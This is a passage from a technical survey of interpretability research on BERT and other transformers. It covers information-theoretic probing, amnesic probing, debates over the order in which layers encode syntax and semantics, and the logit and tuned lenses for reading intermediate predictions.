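Pimentel and colleagues asked what a probe is supposed to measure. If it is the amount of information that a vector $R$ carries about a label $T$, the natural quantity is their mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

that is, the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once one has the vector. That no layer of BERT can add information about the sentence $S$ follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality, by which computation cannot increase this quantity. With $X_\ell$ for all the vectors of layer $\ell$ together,

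$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;X_1) \ge I(T;X_2) \ge \dots$$

Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences produce the same vectors. They consider this assumption mild, since two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. If it holds, one could in principle recover the sentence from any layer. Every layer of BERT then contains exactly as much information about syntax as the raw sentence does, and the true curve of that information across layers is flat.

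A probe that receives only one word's vector is a partial exception. At layer 0 that vector contains no information about the other words, so the first rise in score can reflect information the vector has gained. After the first round of attention, the vector at each position depends on the whole sentence and, by the same assumption, identifies that sentence. Any later rise must therefore mean that the information has become easier for the probe to extract.

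Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because an imperfect probe always underestimates the mutual information and a better one gives a closer estimate. They trained MLP probes on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five languages. In English the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61 bits of total uncertainty. BERT gave more information about dependency labels in every language, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

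In some languages the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative. The true gain in information cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. The negative estimates show that even these strong probes, trained on limited data, partly measured how easily they could extract the labels. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and that simple probes may show whether later components could readily use it. They urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously, and cite description length as related work.

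*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defends probing by replacing the theorem's ideal observer with a learner that has a limited model and finite data. For such a learner, computation can increase the available information, much as decoding a cipher helps a reader who could not have broken it. On this definition, a rise in probe score across layers is meaningful again, but only relative to a particular kind of probe and amount of training data. This justifies comparing layers, but not the stronger claim that BERT's upper layers contain information absent from its lower ones.

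### Where scores peak and where they rise

Even with a fixed probe, researchers can assign a task to the layer with the highest score or to the layer that improves the score most. *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) compares the two methods. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that the tagger in a classical pipeline is the step that adds the tags, even if later steps keep using them.

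Their main score for the gain at layer $\ell$ is

$$G_\ell = \mathrm{Acc}([x_\ell; x_{\ell-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(x_{\ell-1})$$

where the first probe receives the vectors of both layers and the second only those of the lower one. Giving the first probe both vectors prevents information that layer $\ell$ has lost from hiding what it has gained. To compare tasks, they set negative gains to zero and divide each gain by the sum over all layers. This is close to the gains behind Tenney and colleagues' expected layer, except that the comparison reaches back only one layer.

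Kunz and Kuhlmann chose pairs of tasks in which one task should need deeper processing than the other. In the first pair, one task is to tag words that have their most frequent tag, and the other is to tag words that do not, such as "today" when it is part of a network's name. In the second pair, one task is to find the position of a word's parent in the dependency tree, and the other is to find the position of its grandparent. They tested seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language, and the table shows the averages.

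| Task | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of gains in layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less frequent tag | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Probe accuracy peaks more than two layers later for unusual tags than for usual ones, but its largest gain comes earlier for unusual tags. Attention contributes most as soon as it has access to neighbouring words, and unusual tags depend on those words more than usual tags do. In the last column, parents and grandparents keep their expected order, though the largest gains for both fall at about layer 2. Kunz and Kuhlmann take this as a sign that the features most useful for these tasks are surprisingly shallow.

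Accuracy on unusual tags peaked anywhere from layer 4 to layer 11, depending on the model, and no grouping of early layers gave the same order of tasks in all seven models. The models differ in training data and other details as well as language, so the results don't show that language caused the variation. Information can also pass a layer unchanged in the residual stream, or fade and return, which would make a gain over the previous layer hard to interpret.

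### Removing a property

All these scores measure what a probe can extract. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT-base uses the information a probe finds, by deleting that information and measuring how much word prediction worsened.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the part of speech from the vectors. Its weight matrix $W_1$ picks out the directions in the 768-dimensional space that it relies on.
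2. Project every vector onto the space in which those directions are zero. For this projection $P_1$, $W_1 P_1 h = 0$ for every vector $h$, so the classifier can no longer distinguish the tags.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until a classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the commonest tag.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and compare its accuracy with that of the intact model.

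Deleting hundreds of directions might harm the model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. For the results in the table, BERT could see the words it was predicting, and it got about 94% of them right when nothing was removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
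|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can predict phrase boundaries well above chance, yet removing that information did no harm. Entity types gave the highest probe accuracy, but removing them did far less damage than removing parts of speech. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was under 0.09 in absolute value (p = 0.871).

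That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because six properties are too few to detect anything but a very strong relation. The properties also rank in exactly the same order by damage as by number of directions removed, from dependency labels down to phrase ends. Removing dependency labels took out 738 of 768 directions, so little could have survived. After subtracting the damage caused by removing random directions, the correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.58, which is still indistinguishable from chance with only six properties. The phrase-boundary results are better evidence because they show directly that a probe can read a property that doesn't matter to the prediction at that point in the network.

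In a second experiment, BERT had to predict masked words, as in its training. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. The loss was mostly on grammatical words. Accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. The experiment could not assess dependency labels, because random removal lowered accuracy by the same amount as removing them.

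Elazar and colleagues present removal as an extension of probing. They argue that a model cannot use a property that no probe can recover, so probing should come first, though a low score may only mean that the probe was too simple. They also caution that their method removes only what linear classifiers detect and may also remove correlated features. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested two newer removal methods and found that both passed its information controls in two settings where the original method failed, so the size of the original effects is uncertain.

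### Removal at each layer

The removals so far affected only BERT's final vectors. Elazar and colleagues then removed a property at a lower layer, let the remaining layers run, and compared the final predictions with those made after a random removal at the same layer.

With visible words, removing coarse parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where the drop was 41.0 points larger than with the random control. Removing entity types also did the most damage at layer 11, where the difference was 31.1 points. This late position fits the pipeline account for entity types but contradicts it for parts of speech. With masked words, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, entity types at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. Yet probes on masked words recovered parts of speech accurately only towards the top, so the layer where a property is easiest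 to read can be far from the layer where removing it does the most damage.

A recovery test by Elazar and colleagues gives reason to doubt their conclusion that removal reveals which layers are responsible for processing a property. They removed parts of speech at one layer and trained new probes on the layers above. With visible words, removal at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while removal higher up lowered it by 17 to 46. Later layers apparently rebuilt much of what was missing, and a late removal left fewer layers to do this, which may account for some of the damage at layer 11.

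The later layers recovered much less of the removed part-of-speech information when words were masked. After removal at layer 2, probes on those layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. BERT could presumably rebuild a visible word's part of speech from the word itself, but it can't do this when the word is masked. Most probing studies, including Tenney and colleagues', used visible words, so the order they found may not hold for masked words, which BERT's training largely depends on.

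### Predicting the vectors from the features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe starts from linguistic features and tries to reconstruct the model's vector with a linear regression. For BERT-base, the syntactic features include each word's part of speech, dependency label and depth in the syntax tree, while a fastText vector stands for the word itself. The error measure is the unexplained variance,

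$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}$$

the squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared variation of the vectors. One then leaves out a group of features, fits the regression again, and records how much the unexplained variance rises. The rise measures what that group contributes beyond all the others, which addresses the problem of word identity that Hewitt and Liang had raised.

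At every layer of BERT-base, leaving out either the word vectors or the syntactic features increased the error, and leaving out the word vectors increased it more. Syntax therefore explains something about BERT's vectors that word identity does not. Which of the two contributes more is less certain, because the measured contribution of a group of features depends on how many there are and how rich they are.

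The contrast with ordinary probes was clearest in speech models. In one of them, a conventional probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer, but phonetic features contributed more to the reconstruction than the speaker's identity did. An easily readable property may occupy only a small part of the vector, though that part may still be decisive for the output. Shen and colleagues stress that their method is observational and cannot show what the model uses.

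### Scores for locating a property

The table lists the main scores that studies use to place a property at a layer.

| Score | What it locates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer accuracy | The layer where a given probe labels the most cases correctly | The probe may learn the task itself, and differences between good layers can be smaller than those between random seeds |
| Cumulative gain | The depth at which further cases become readable | Easy cases pull it towards low layers, and it depends on the score at layer 0 |
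| Mixing weight | The layers that a probe draws on when it has access to all of them | Vector lengths differ between layers, and a heavily weighted layer may add nothing new |
| Selectivity | The layer where a probe does much better on real labels than on random word labels | It can rise because word identity fades, with no improvement on the real labels |
| Description length | The layer from which a probe learns the labels with the least data or the simplest rule | Ease of learning for a probe does not imply that the model uses the property |
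| Removal effect | The layer at which deleting the property does most damage to the output | Deletion may take other information with it, and later layers can repair early damage |

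## 2020–2022: re-examining the order of BERT's layers

If the choice of score can move a task by several layers, the order of the tasks may be no more reliable than their positions. Tenney and colleagues based that order on two sizes of one English model. Other researchers soon ran similar probes on different models, sorted the test examples by how much text they span, and checked the published numbers with statistical tests.

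### Dutch and multilingual BERT

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained edge probes on BERTje, a 12-layer Dutch BERT, and on multilingual BERT, pretrained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. The tasks were Dutch part-of-speech tagging, dependency labeling, entity typing and coreference.

The Dutch study reports roughly the same order as in English and doesn't identify any task as out of order. But the English order it uses for comparison puts entity types before dependencies, while the abstract by Tenney and colleagues puts parsing before entities. The Dutch results therefore support parts of speech coming first and coreference last better than they support the order in between. The position of entities again depends on very few cases, since entity accuracy stayed between 97.9% and 99.1% at every depth.

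The mixing weights were largest between layers 5 and 9, and they peaked at lower layers in multilingual BERT than in BERTje on all six datasets. Models of the same size can evidently handle the same tasks at different depths. The type of text mattered much less, and encyclopedia articles and news gave nearly the same curves for parts of speech and dependencies.

De Vries and colleagues also found differences between word classes that are averaged out when part-of-speech tagging is assigned a single layer number. They trained a probe on each layer of both models, 26 in all, and every probe labeled the same 85% of the test words correctly. On the remaining 1,720 words, accuracy changed across the layers in ways that depended on word class. Accuracy on closed classes, such as determiners, rose for about six layers and then levelled off. Verbs kept improving for longer than nouns did, while adjectives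 and adverbs became harder to identify in the upper layers. For example, BERTje's probes correctly labeled "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as an adjective at the bottom and top of the stack, but labeled it as a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9.

### The same tasks in XLNet and ELECTRA

BERTje and multilingual BERT share BERT's design. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT with two related 12-layer models, XLNet and ELECTRA, to see whether the training objective matters. XLNet predicts the tokens of a text in random order, so it learns to use context from both sides. ELECTRA receives a text in which a second network has replaced some tokens, and learns to tell whether each token is original.

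They avoided mixing weights because XLNet's embeddings are far shorter than the vectors in higher layers, which inflates the weight of layer 0. Toshniwal and colleagues may therefore have been wrong to conclude from such a weight in 2020 that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference. BERT's vectors have similar lengths at all layers, so the problem is smaller for the 2019 results.

Fayyaz and colleagues measured description length instead, separately at each layer, and converted it into compression:

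$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{description length}}$$

The numerator is the cost of sending $N$ labels with $K$ possible values without any model. A compression of 1 means that the vectors don't help, and higher values mean that the labels are easier to learn from them. Their full results give these layers of highest compression:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 | 6 | 8 |
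| Entity type | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Semantic roles | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Coreference | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Relations | 9 | 10 | 8 |

In all three models, semantic roles peak at a lower layer than dependencies, the reverse of the classical order. Coreference peaks at or near the top of the list, as the pipeline account predicts. But some peaks are nearly flat. BERT's compression for semantic roles is 13.94 at layer 7 and 13.88 at layer 8, and XLNet's compression for coreference hardly changes from layer 4 to layer 9.

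Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that linguistic knowledge is encoded in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. They base this on a centre of gravity calculated from compression instead of mixing weights. For coreference, it is about 6.1 in XLNet, 6.5 in BERT and 6.8 in ELECTRA; equal compression at every layer would give 6. It differs even less between tasks than between models, since it is also 6.5 for dependencies in BERT.

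The models differ more in how much linguistic information their top layers retain. Between each model's best layer and layer 12, compression for dependencies falls from 14.1 to 7.3 in XLNet, from 15.3 to 11.1 in BERT and from 16.2 to 13.6 in ELECTRA. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that BERT and XLNet lose this information because they have to recover particular tokens, while ELECTRA has to keep more context to detect replaced tokens. This explanation is plausible but untested, because XLNet also differs from BERT in architecture. If it is right, ELECTRA's greater "depth" mostly reflects a smaller loss in the last layers and has little to do with the order in which a model processes linguistic information.

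### Context length

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the 2019 findings on BERT-base but disputed what they mean. Tasks differ in how much text an example covers as well as in linguistic type, and BERT might need more layers for longer stretches whatever the task. They define context length as the number of tokens whose processing a prediction requires at a minimum. In practice, they take the distance from the start of the earlier marked span to the end of the later one:

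$$C = j_2 - i_1$$

Here $i_1$ is the position of the first token in the first span, and $j_2$ is the position of the last token in the second span. For tasks with one span, both positions come from that span. In "Toronto lost its best pitcher," the coreference between "Toronto" and "its" has context length 2, the semantic role linking "lost" and "its best pitcher" has length 3, and the entity "Toronto" has length 0.

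They computed the expected layer for seven of the eight edge-probing tasks, leaving out part-of-speech tagging. As they included examples with longer contexts, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. They then grouped the test examples by context length and computed the expected layer for each group. In every group, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. Yet if all the dependency examples have context lengths of 9 or more and all the entity examples have context lengths between 3 and 5, dependencies have the higher expected layer.

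An invented example with less extreme proportions shows how this can happen.

| Context length | Expected layer, dependencies | Expected layer, entities | Share of dependency examples | Share of entity examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 2 | 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 3–5 | 3 | 4 | 30% | 15% |
| 6 or more | 5 | 6 | 50% | 5% |
| Weighted average | 3.8 | 3.3 | | |

Dependencies are one layer lower in every row but half a layer higher on average, because half of them are long and most entities are short. (The simple average assumes that the layers improve the score equally in each row.)

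To compare two tasks fairly, Slobodkin and colleagues use the natural direct effect, a quantity from causal analysis. It gives both tasks the same mix of context lengths:

$$\text{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big( E[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E[\ell \mid c, t_1] \big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

$E[\ell \mid c, t]$ is the expected layer of task $t$ for examples in range $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of task $t_1$'s examples in that range. If $t_1$ is dependencies and $t_2$ is entities, the effect in the invented table is 1 layer, whereas the plain difference between the averages is −0.5.

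In the real data, this correction made the gap between one pair of tasks more than 50 times larger and shrank another by 86%. The first gap changed by 1.24 layers, so it must have started at a few hundredths of a layer, which is why the ratio is so large. The second gap shrank by 0.73 layers, which is still a lot when most differences between tasks are small.

Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by freely choosing the mix of lengths for each task. About 96% of the 5,040 orderings of seven tasks remain impossible under any mix. One of the 196 rankings runs from constituents through dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities and coreference to proto-roles. It keeps constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference in Tenney and colleagues' order, and the tasks that move are those whose places were already doubtful. But even these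 four can change order, since constituents end up above semantic roles if all the constituents are long and all the semantic-role examples are short.

### Is context length a confounder?

Slobodkin and colleagues treat context length as a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. The task partly determines the context length, which in turn affects the expected layer. A confounder, by contrast, influences both of the things being compared and can make them appear linked when they are not. Treating length as a mediator seems right for much of the variation. A pronoun often stands far from the noun it refers to, and coreference consists of finding that noun, so removing length altogether would remove part of what makes coreference a "higher" task. Peters and colleagues had explained the order in the same way in 2018.

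Some of the variation does come from the dataset, though. A corpus of long sentences will contain longer dependencies than a corpus of short ones, but this doesn't make parsing a higher-level task. Any comparison of tasks taken from different corpora, such as the 2019 tasks, has to control for this variation.

What else to control for depends on the claim. If the claim is only that BERT handles short-range information before long-range information, context length is the explanation and should not be controlled for. If the claim is that BERT handles syntax before semantics because of the kind of information each involves, testing it requires comparing examples of equal context length. The pipeline account does better on this stricter test than one might expect. Dependencies came at lower layers than entities in every range, and constituents came at lower layers than semantic roles. The first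 result agrees with the order in the 2019 abstract, though the uncorrected averages can hide this agreement.

Context length is too crude a measure to settle the question. For example, "Toronto" has a context length of 0 as an entity, but its type depends on "pitcher," four words later. Entities may therefore appear in higher layers than dependencies with the same context length because they depend on distant words that the measure leaves out.

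Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, suggest that distance isn't the only factor. They masked each word of a corpus of web reviews in turn and passed BERT-base's intermediate vectors directly to its word-prediction layer, without training a probe. In one review, the masked word was "us", and although "our" and "we" were close by, "us" did not become BERT's top prediction until layer 11.

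Across the corpus, the expected layer was 3.68 for predicting a word of the right part of speech and 5.22 for predicting the right word. They present this as support for the probing results. But the order is partly built into the comparison, because the right word nearly always has the right part of speech. The expected layer also varied more between word classes than between the two tests. The expected layer for the part of speech was 2.16 for determiners and 6.68 for proper nouns, and the expected layer for the exact determiner was only 3.11.

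### Correlation with the pipeline order

Niu and colleagues checked how closely the published results follow the classical order. They numbered the eight edge-probing tasks from 1 to 8, with parts of speech first and relations last, and correlated these numbers with several measures of BERT-large's layers.

| Measure | Pearson's r with task order | p |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
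| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Concentration of the gains on a few layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |
| Decline of the gains with depth | −0.793 | 0.02 |

The centre-of-gravity measure shows no reliable sign of a pipeline. This is hard to reconcile with Tenney and colleagues' description of the trend as consistent across both measures. The best statistical evidence for their claim is the expected layer, which agrees very closely with the pipeline order.

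Niu and colleagues object that the expected layer is not a proper measure of depth. They regard layer numbers as ordinal, giving an order but not a distance, so they consider it a mistake to average them. This objection seems too strong, because a layer number also counts the blocks the model has applied, and one can average counts. However, one can't assume that each block does an equal amount of processing.

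Their other observation is more damaging. In six of the eight tasks, the largest gain comes at layer 1, and in all eight it comes within the first four layers. The expected layer therefore depends mainly on how much the higher layers add afterwards. A task that gains 10 points at layer 1 and 1 point at layer 20 has an expected layer of

$$\frac{1 \cdot 10 + 20 \cdot 1}{11} \approx 2.7$$

although nothing happens near layer 2.7. When every task gains most at the bottom, a task with more evenly spread gains will nearly always have a higher expected layer. This explains why concentration follows the task order almost as closely as the expected layer does. According to Niu and colleagues, the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

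They therefore tried Kendall's tau, which uses only ranks. It compares two orderings by counting the pairs that agree, subtracting the pairs that disagree, and scaling the result to between −1 and 1. For each task, they used it to measure how consistently the gains shrink from layer to layer. The values range from 0.659 for parts of speech to 0.261 for relations, and they correlate with the task order at −0.793, as shown in the table. But this correlation includes proto-roles and relations, which were never steps of the classical pipeline. Without them, it weakens to about −0.70, which is no longer statistically significant with only six tasks (p ≈ 0.12).

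They applied Kendall's tau more directly to the ten sentence-level tasks of Jawahar and colleagues, comparing each task's best layer with its group (surface, syntactic or semantic). Tau was 0.596 over all ten tasks and 0.269 without the two surface tasks. When they assigned each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the best overall accuracy, tau was 0.455 over all ten tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks. By these figures, BERT's layers separate surface tasks from the rest but hardly separate syntactic tasks from semantic ones.

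That conclusion depends on how one classifies the tasks. Jawahar and colleagues counted tense, subject number and object number as semantic, but Niu and colleagues agree that these are arguably syntactic or morphological. If all three are moved to the syntactic group, tau for the best layers of the eight remaining tasks rises from 0.269 to about 0.60. Only two semantic tasks are then left, so the higher value hardly confirms the pipeline, but 0.269 is also weak evidence against it.

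### GridLoc

Tenney and colleagues used the same mixing weights for every sentence. Niu and colleagues designed a probe called GridLoc that can change its weights from sentence to sentence and also assigns weights to the positions within a sentence. It works in three steps.

1. At each layer $\ell$, a small recurrent network reads the sentence's vectors and gives each token $t$ a weight $a_t^{(\ell)}$. The weighted sum is a single vector for that layer, $\hat{h}^{(\ell)} = \sum_t a_t^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)}$.
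2. The probe gives each layer a weight $b_\ell$ based on this vector and adds the layers up, $\tilde{h} = \sum_\ell b_\ell \hat{h}^{(\ell)}$.
3. An MLP predicts the label from $\tilde{h}$.

After training, the two sets of weights show which tokens and layers the probe relied on. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the ten sentence-level tasks with BERT-base, using 20 random seeds and recording 30 epochs (passes through the training data) for each, which gave 600 results per task. Kendall's tau between the preferred layer and the task's group was 0.503 for all the tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks, much as before. The 600 results are not fully independent, because they come from only 20 training runs. They also include early epochs, before the weights had settled, which took about 15 epochs in one run that they show.

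The preferred layer varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers for the tense task but only 0.6 for the depth of the syntax tree. This variation is consistent with the claim of Tenney and colleagues, who described the order only on average. The effect of the random seed is more troubling. On the task of detecting disturbed word order, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. Since BERT and the sentences were the same, this difference can only come from the probe.

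The token weights were much more stable. For nine of the ten tasks, GridLoc relied on the same token at nearly every layer, usually for an obvious reason. It relied on the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for subject number, and the conjunction between the clauses for swapped clauses. Niu and colleagues consider this a stronger regularity than any they found across layers. But it is little evidence of when BERT works out each property. A sentence shows its tense on the verb, for example, so a probe for tense will rely on the verb at any depth.

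Tree depth was the exception. For this task, GridLoc relied on prepositions in the lower layers (layer 3.2 on average) and on nouns in higher layers (7.3). The classical pipeline assigns all parts of speech in a single step, but the probe drew on these two about four layers apart.

### Small phrases before whole clauses

More recent evidence supports a different kind of order. *Derivational Probing* (2025) examines whether BERT builds the parts of a syntax tree before the whole. In "Toronto lost its best pitcher," for example, the links from "its" and "best" to "pitcher" form a small part of the tree, the object phrase. The links from "lost" to "Toronto" and "pitcher" form the overall structure of the clause.

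The method trains a matrix $B$ so that distances between words approximate the number of steps between them in the dependency tree:

$$d(i,j) = \lVert B m_i - B m_j \rVert$$

Here $m_i$ is the vector of word $i$, a mix of its vectors from layer 0 up to the layer under study. An algorithm then connects the words into the tree with the shortest total distance. The score is the share of correct links. Its rise from layer to layer gives a separate expected layer for each small unit and for the frame.

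On single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, the frame had the highest expected layer in BERT-base and BERT-large for all four sentence types, averaged over five seeds. In GPT-2 small and medium, the frame and the smaller units had nearly the same expected layer. BERT thus shows an order from smaller to larger units that may not hold for decoder models.

The result fits the pipeline's general idea that simple structures come before complex ones, but it only orders structures within one step of the pipeline, parsing. Distance might also explain the order, since a verb and its object are often further apart than an article and its noun, and *Derivational Probing* does not break down its expected layers by the length of the link.

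The same work tried to connect this order to behaviour, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes," where BERT should prefer "avoid" to "avoids." When the models chose wrongly, BERT-base tended to have formed the frame too early and BERT-large too late. *Derivational Probing* suggests that the best time to join the parts is somewhere in between. But BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentences and BERT-large on 17, so these opposite tendencies may be due to chance.

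## 2019–2026: reading a model's prediction from its intermediate layers

Besides probing which labels a classifier can read from a layer, researchers have studied what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. This approach needs no linguistic labels and applies to both encoder and decoder models, but the results depend on how the layer's intermediate vector is converted into a prediction.

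### How the training task shapes the layers

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three six-layer transformers with the same design, data and starting weights. One was trained to predict the next token, like a decoder model, one to predict masked tokens, like BERT, and one as the encoder of a translation system.

To measure how much a vector reflected the token at its position, they sorted five million vectors from each layer into 10,000 clusters and estimated the mutual information between cluster and token. Because the clusters are coarse, the estimate shows how strongly the token shapes its vector, not whether a good probe could still recover the token.

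In the next-token model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer. It fell much less in the translation model, which must preserve the words it will translate. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then rose in the top two layers, even though the token was visible in the input. Voita and colleagues call the first phase context encoding and the second token reconstruction. When they replaced some input tokens with random ones, information about the replacement fell across the layers while information about the original token rose.

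Voita and colleagues found a similar exchange in grammar. A supertag is a detailed grammatical label that specifies what a word combines with on its left and right. In the next-token model, vectors for words whose supertags had similar left halves first moved closer together. In higher layers, this grouping faded and the right half, which concerns words still to come, became more important. In the masked-word model, the whole supertag became less important in the higher layers. Voita and colleagues connect this loss with Tenney and colleagues' finding that BERT's top layers contribute less to linguistic tasks.

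BERT's top layers may lose linguistic information because they have to recover particular tokens. Voita and colleagues' experiment used small models, but it is better evidence for this than Fayyaz and colleagues' later comparison because it changed only the training task. If this explanation is right, the upper end of BERT's supposed pipeline partly reflects masked-word training.

### The logit lens

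In 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described a direct way to follow a decoder model's prediction, in a post called *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the vector at an intermediate layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x_\ell) = W_U \, \text{Norm}(x_\ell)$$

In the intact model, the layers above $\ell$ add their contributions before this last step, so the actual logits are

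$$W_U \, \text{Norm}\Big(x_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero, as if one had deleted every layer above $\ell$.

Nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave words of the right part of speech or style, and predictions improved further in the layers after that. For the text "an aut" in a passage about GPT-3, earlier layers predicted "oreceptor" and only later layers predicted "oregressive," which completes "autoregressive." The token ranked first at the final layer usually ranked high by the middle layers.

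In the post, nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once, because the first layer's output was already more like the final prediction than like the input. In an addendum, nostalgebraist softened this conclusion. The first layer's jump was much smaller when measured by KL divergence from the input, and many input tokens kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. These results are closer to the gradual loss that Voita and colleagues had found.

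The logit lens works because layers add to a shared vector and because training penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. But as nostalgebraist points out, another model could compute the same outputs while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the logit lens would then return nonsense. A layer that the logit lens can't read may therefore still contain a good prediction in a different format.

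### The tuned lens

The logit lens works poorly on several models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that for BLOOM and a small OPT model, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average logit lens prediction over many texts differed from the average final output by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

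Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. The higher layers may add a similar amount to every vector, which the logit lens leaves out, and the directions that carry information gradually change with depth. Their tuned lens therefore learns a vector $b_\ell$ and a matrix $A_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The model stays frozen while training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output. The lens's predictions were much less biased and closer to the final output in every model family tested. Training never uses the true next token, so Belrose and colleagues argue that it does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned.

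That argument doesn't rule out that the lens does some of the computation that the model does in later layers. For example, a lens for layer 1 can learn to predict "Obama" after "Barack" from the current token alone, even if the model only makes this prediction much later. The lens would then reproduce the model's output without learning anything the model lacks, but it would show the prediction at too early a layer.

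*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives figures for the size of the correction in a 12-layer model. The table lists how often each lens's top token was the true next token.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Both columns rise slowly at first and faster in the upper half, so the general shape is the same with either lens. But the tuned lens reaches any given accuracy at a lower layer. At layer 0, the model has computed nothing beyond the embedding, so the tuned lens's higher accuracy there can only come from the lens itself.

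Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's own vectors. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. This is good evidence that the lens uses information that matters to the model, but it doesn't show that the model has already turned this information into a prediction at that layer. In the "Barack" example, removing the token's identity would harm both the lens's prediction and the model's, regardless of the layer at which the model gets from "Barack" to "Obama."

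### Iterative inference

Lens readings usually approach the final output smoothly. Belrose and colleagues explain this by iterative inference, the hypothesis that each layer makes a small improvement to one running prediction. The idea comes from Jastrzębski and colleagues' work on image classifiers, *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017). Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the loss, or prediction error, when the final classifier reads the vector $x$, and let $u_k = a_k + m_k$ be the update from layer $k$. If the updates are small, then

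$$\mathcal{L}(x_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(x_\ell) + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_{k-1})$$

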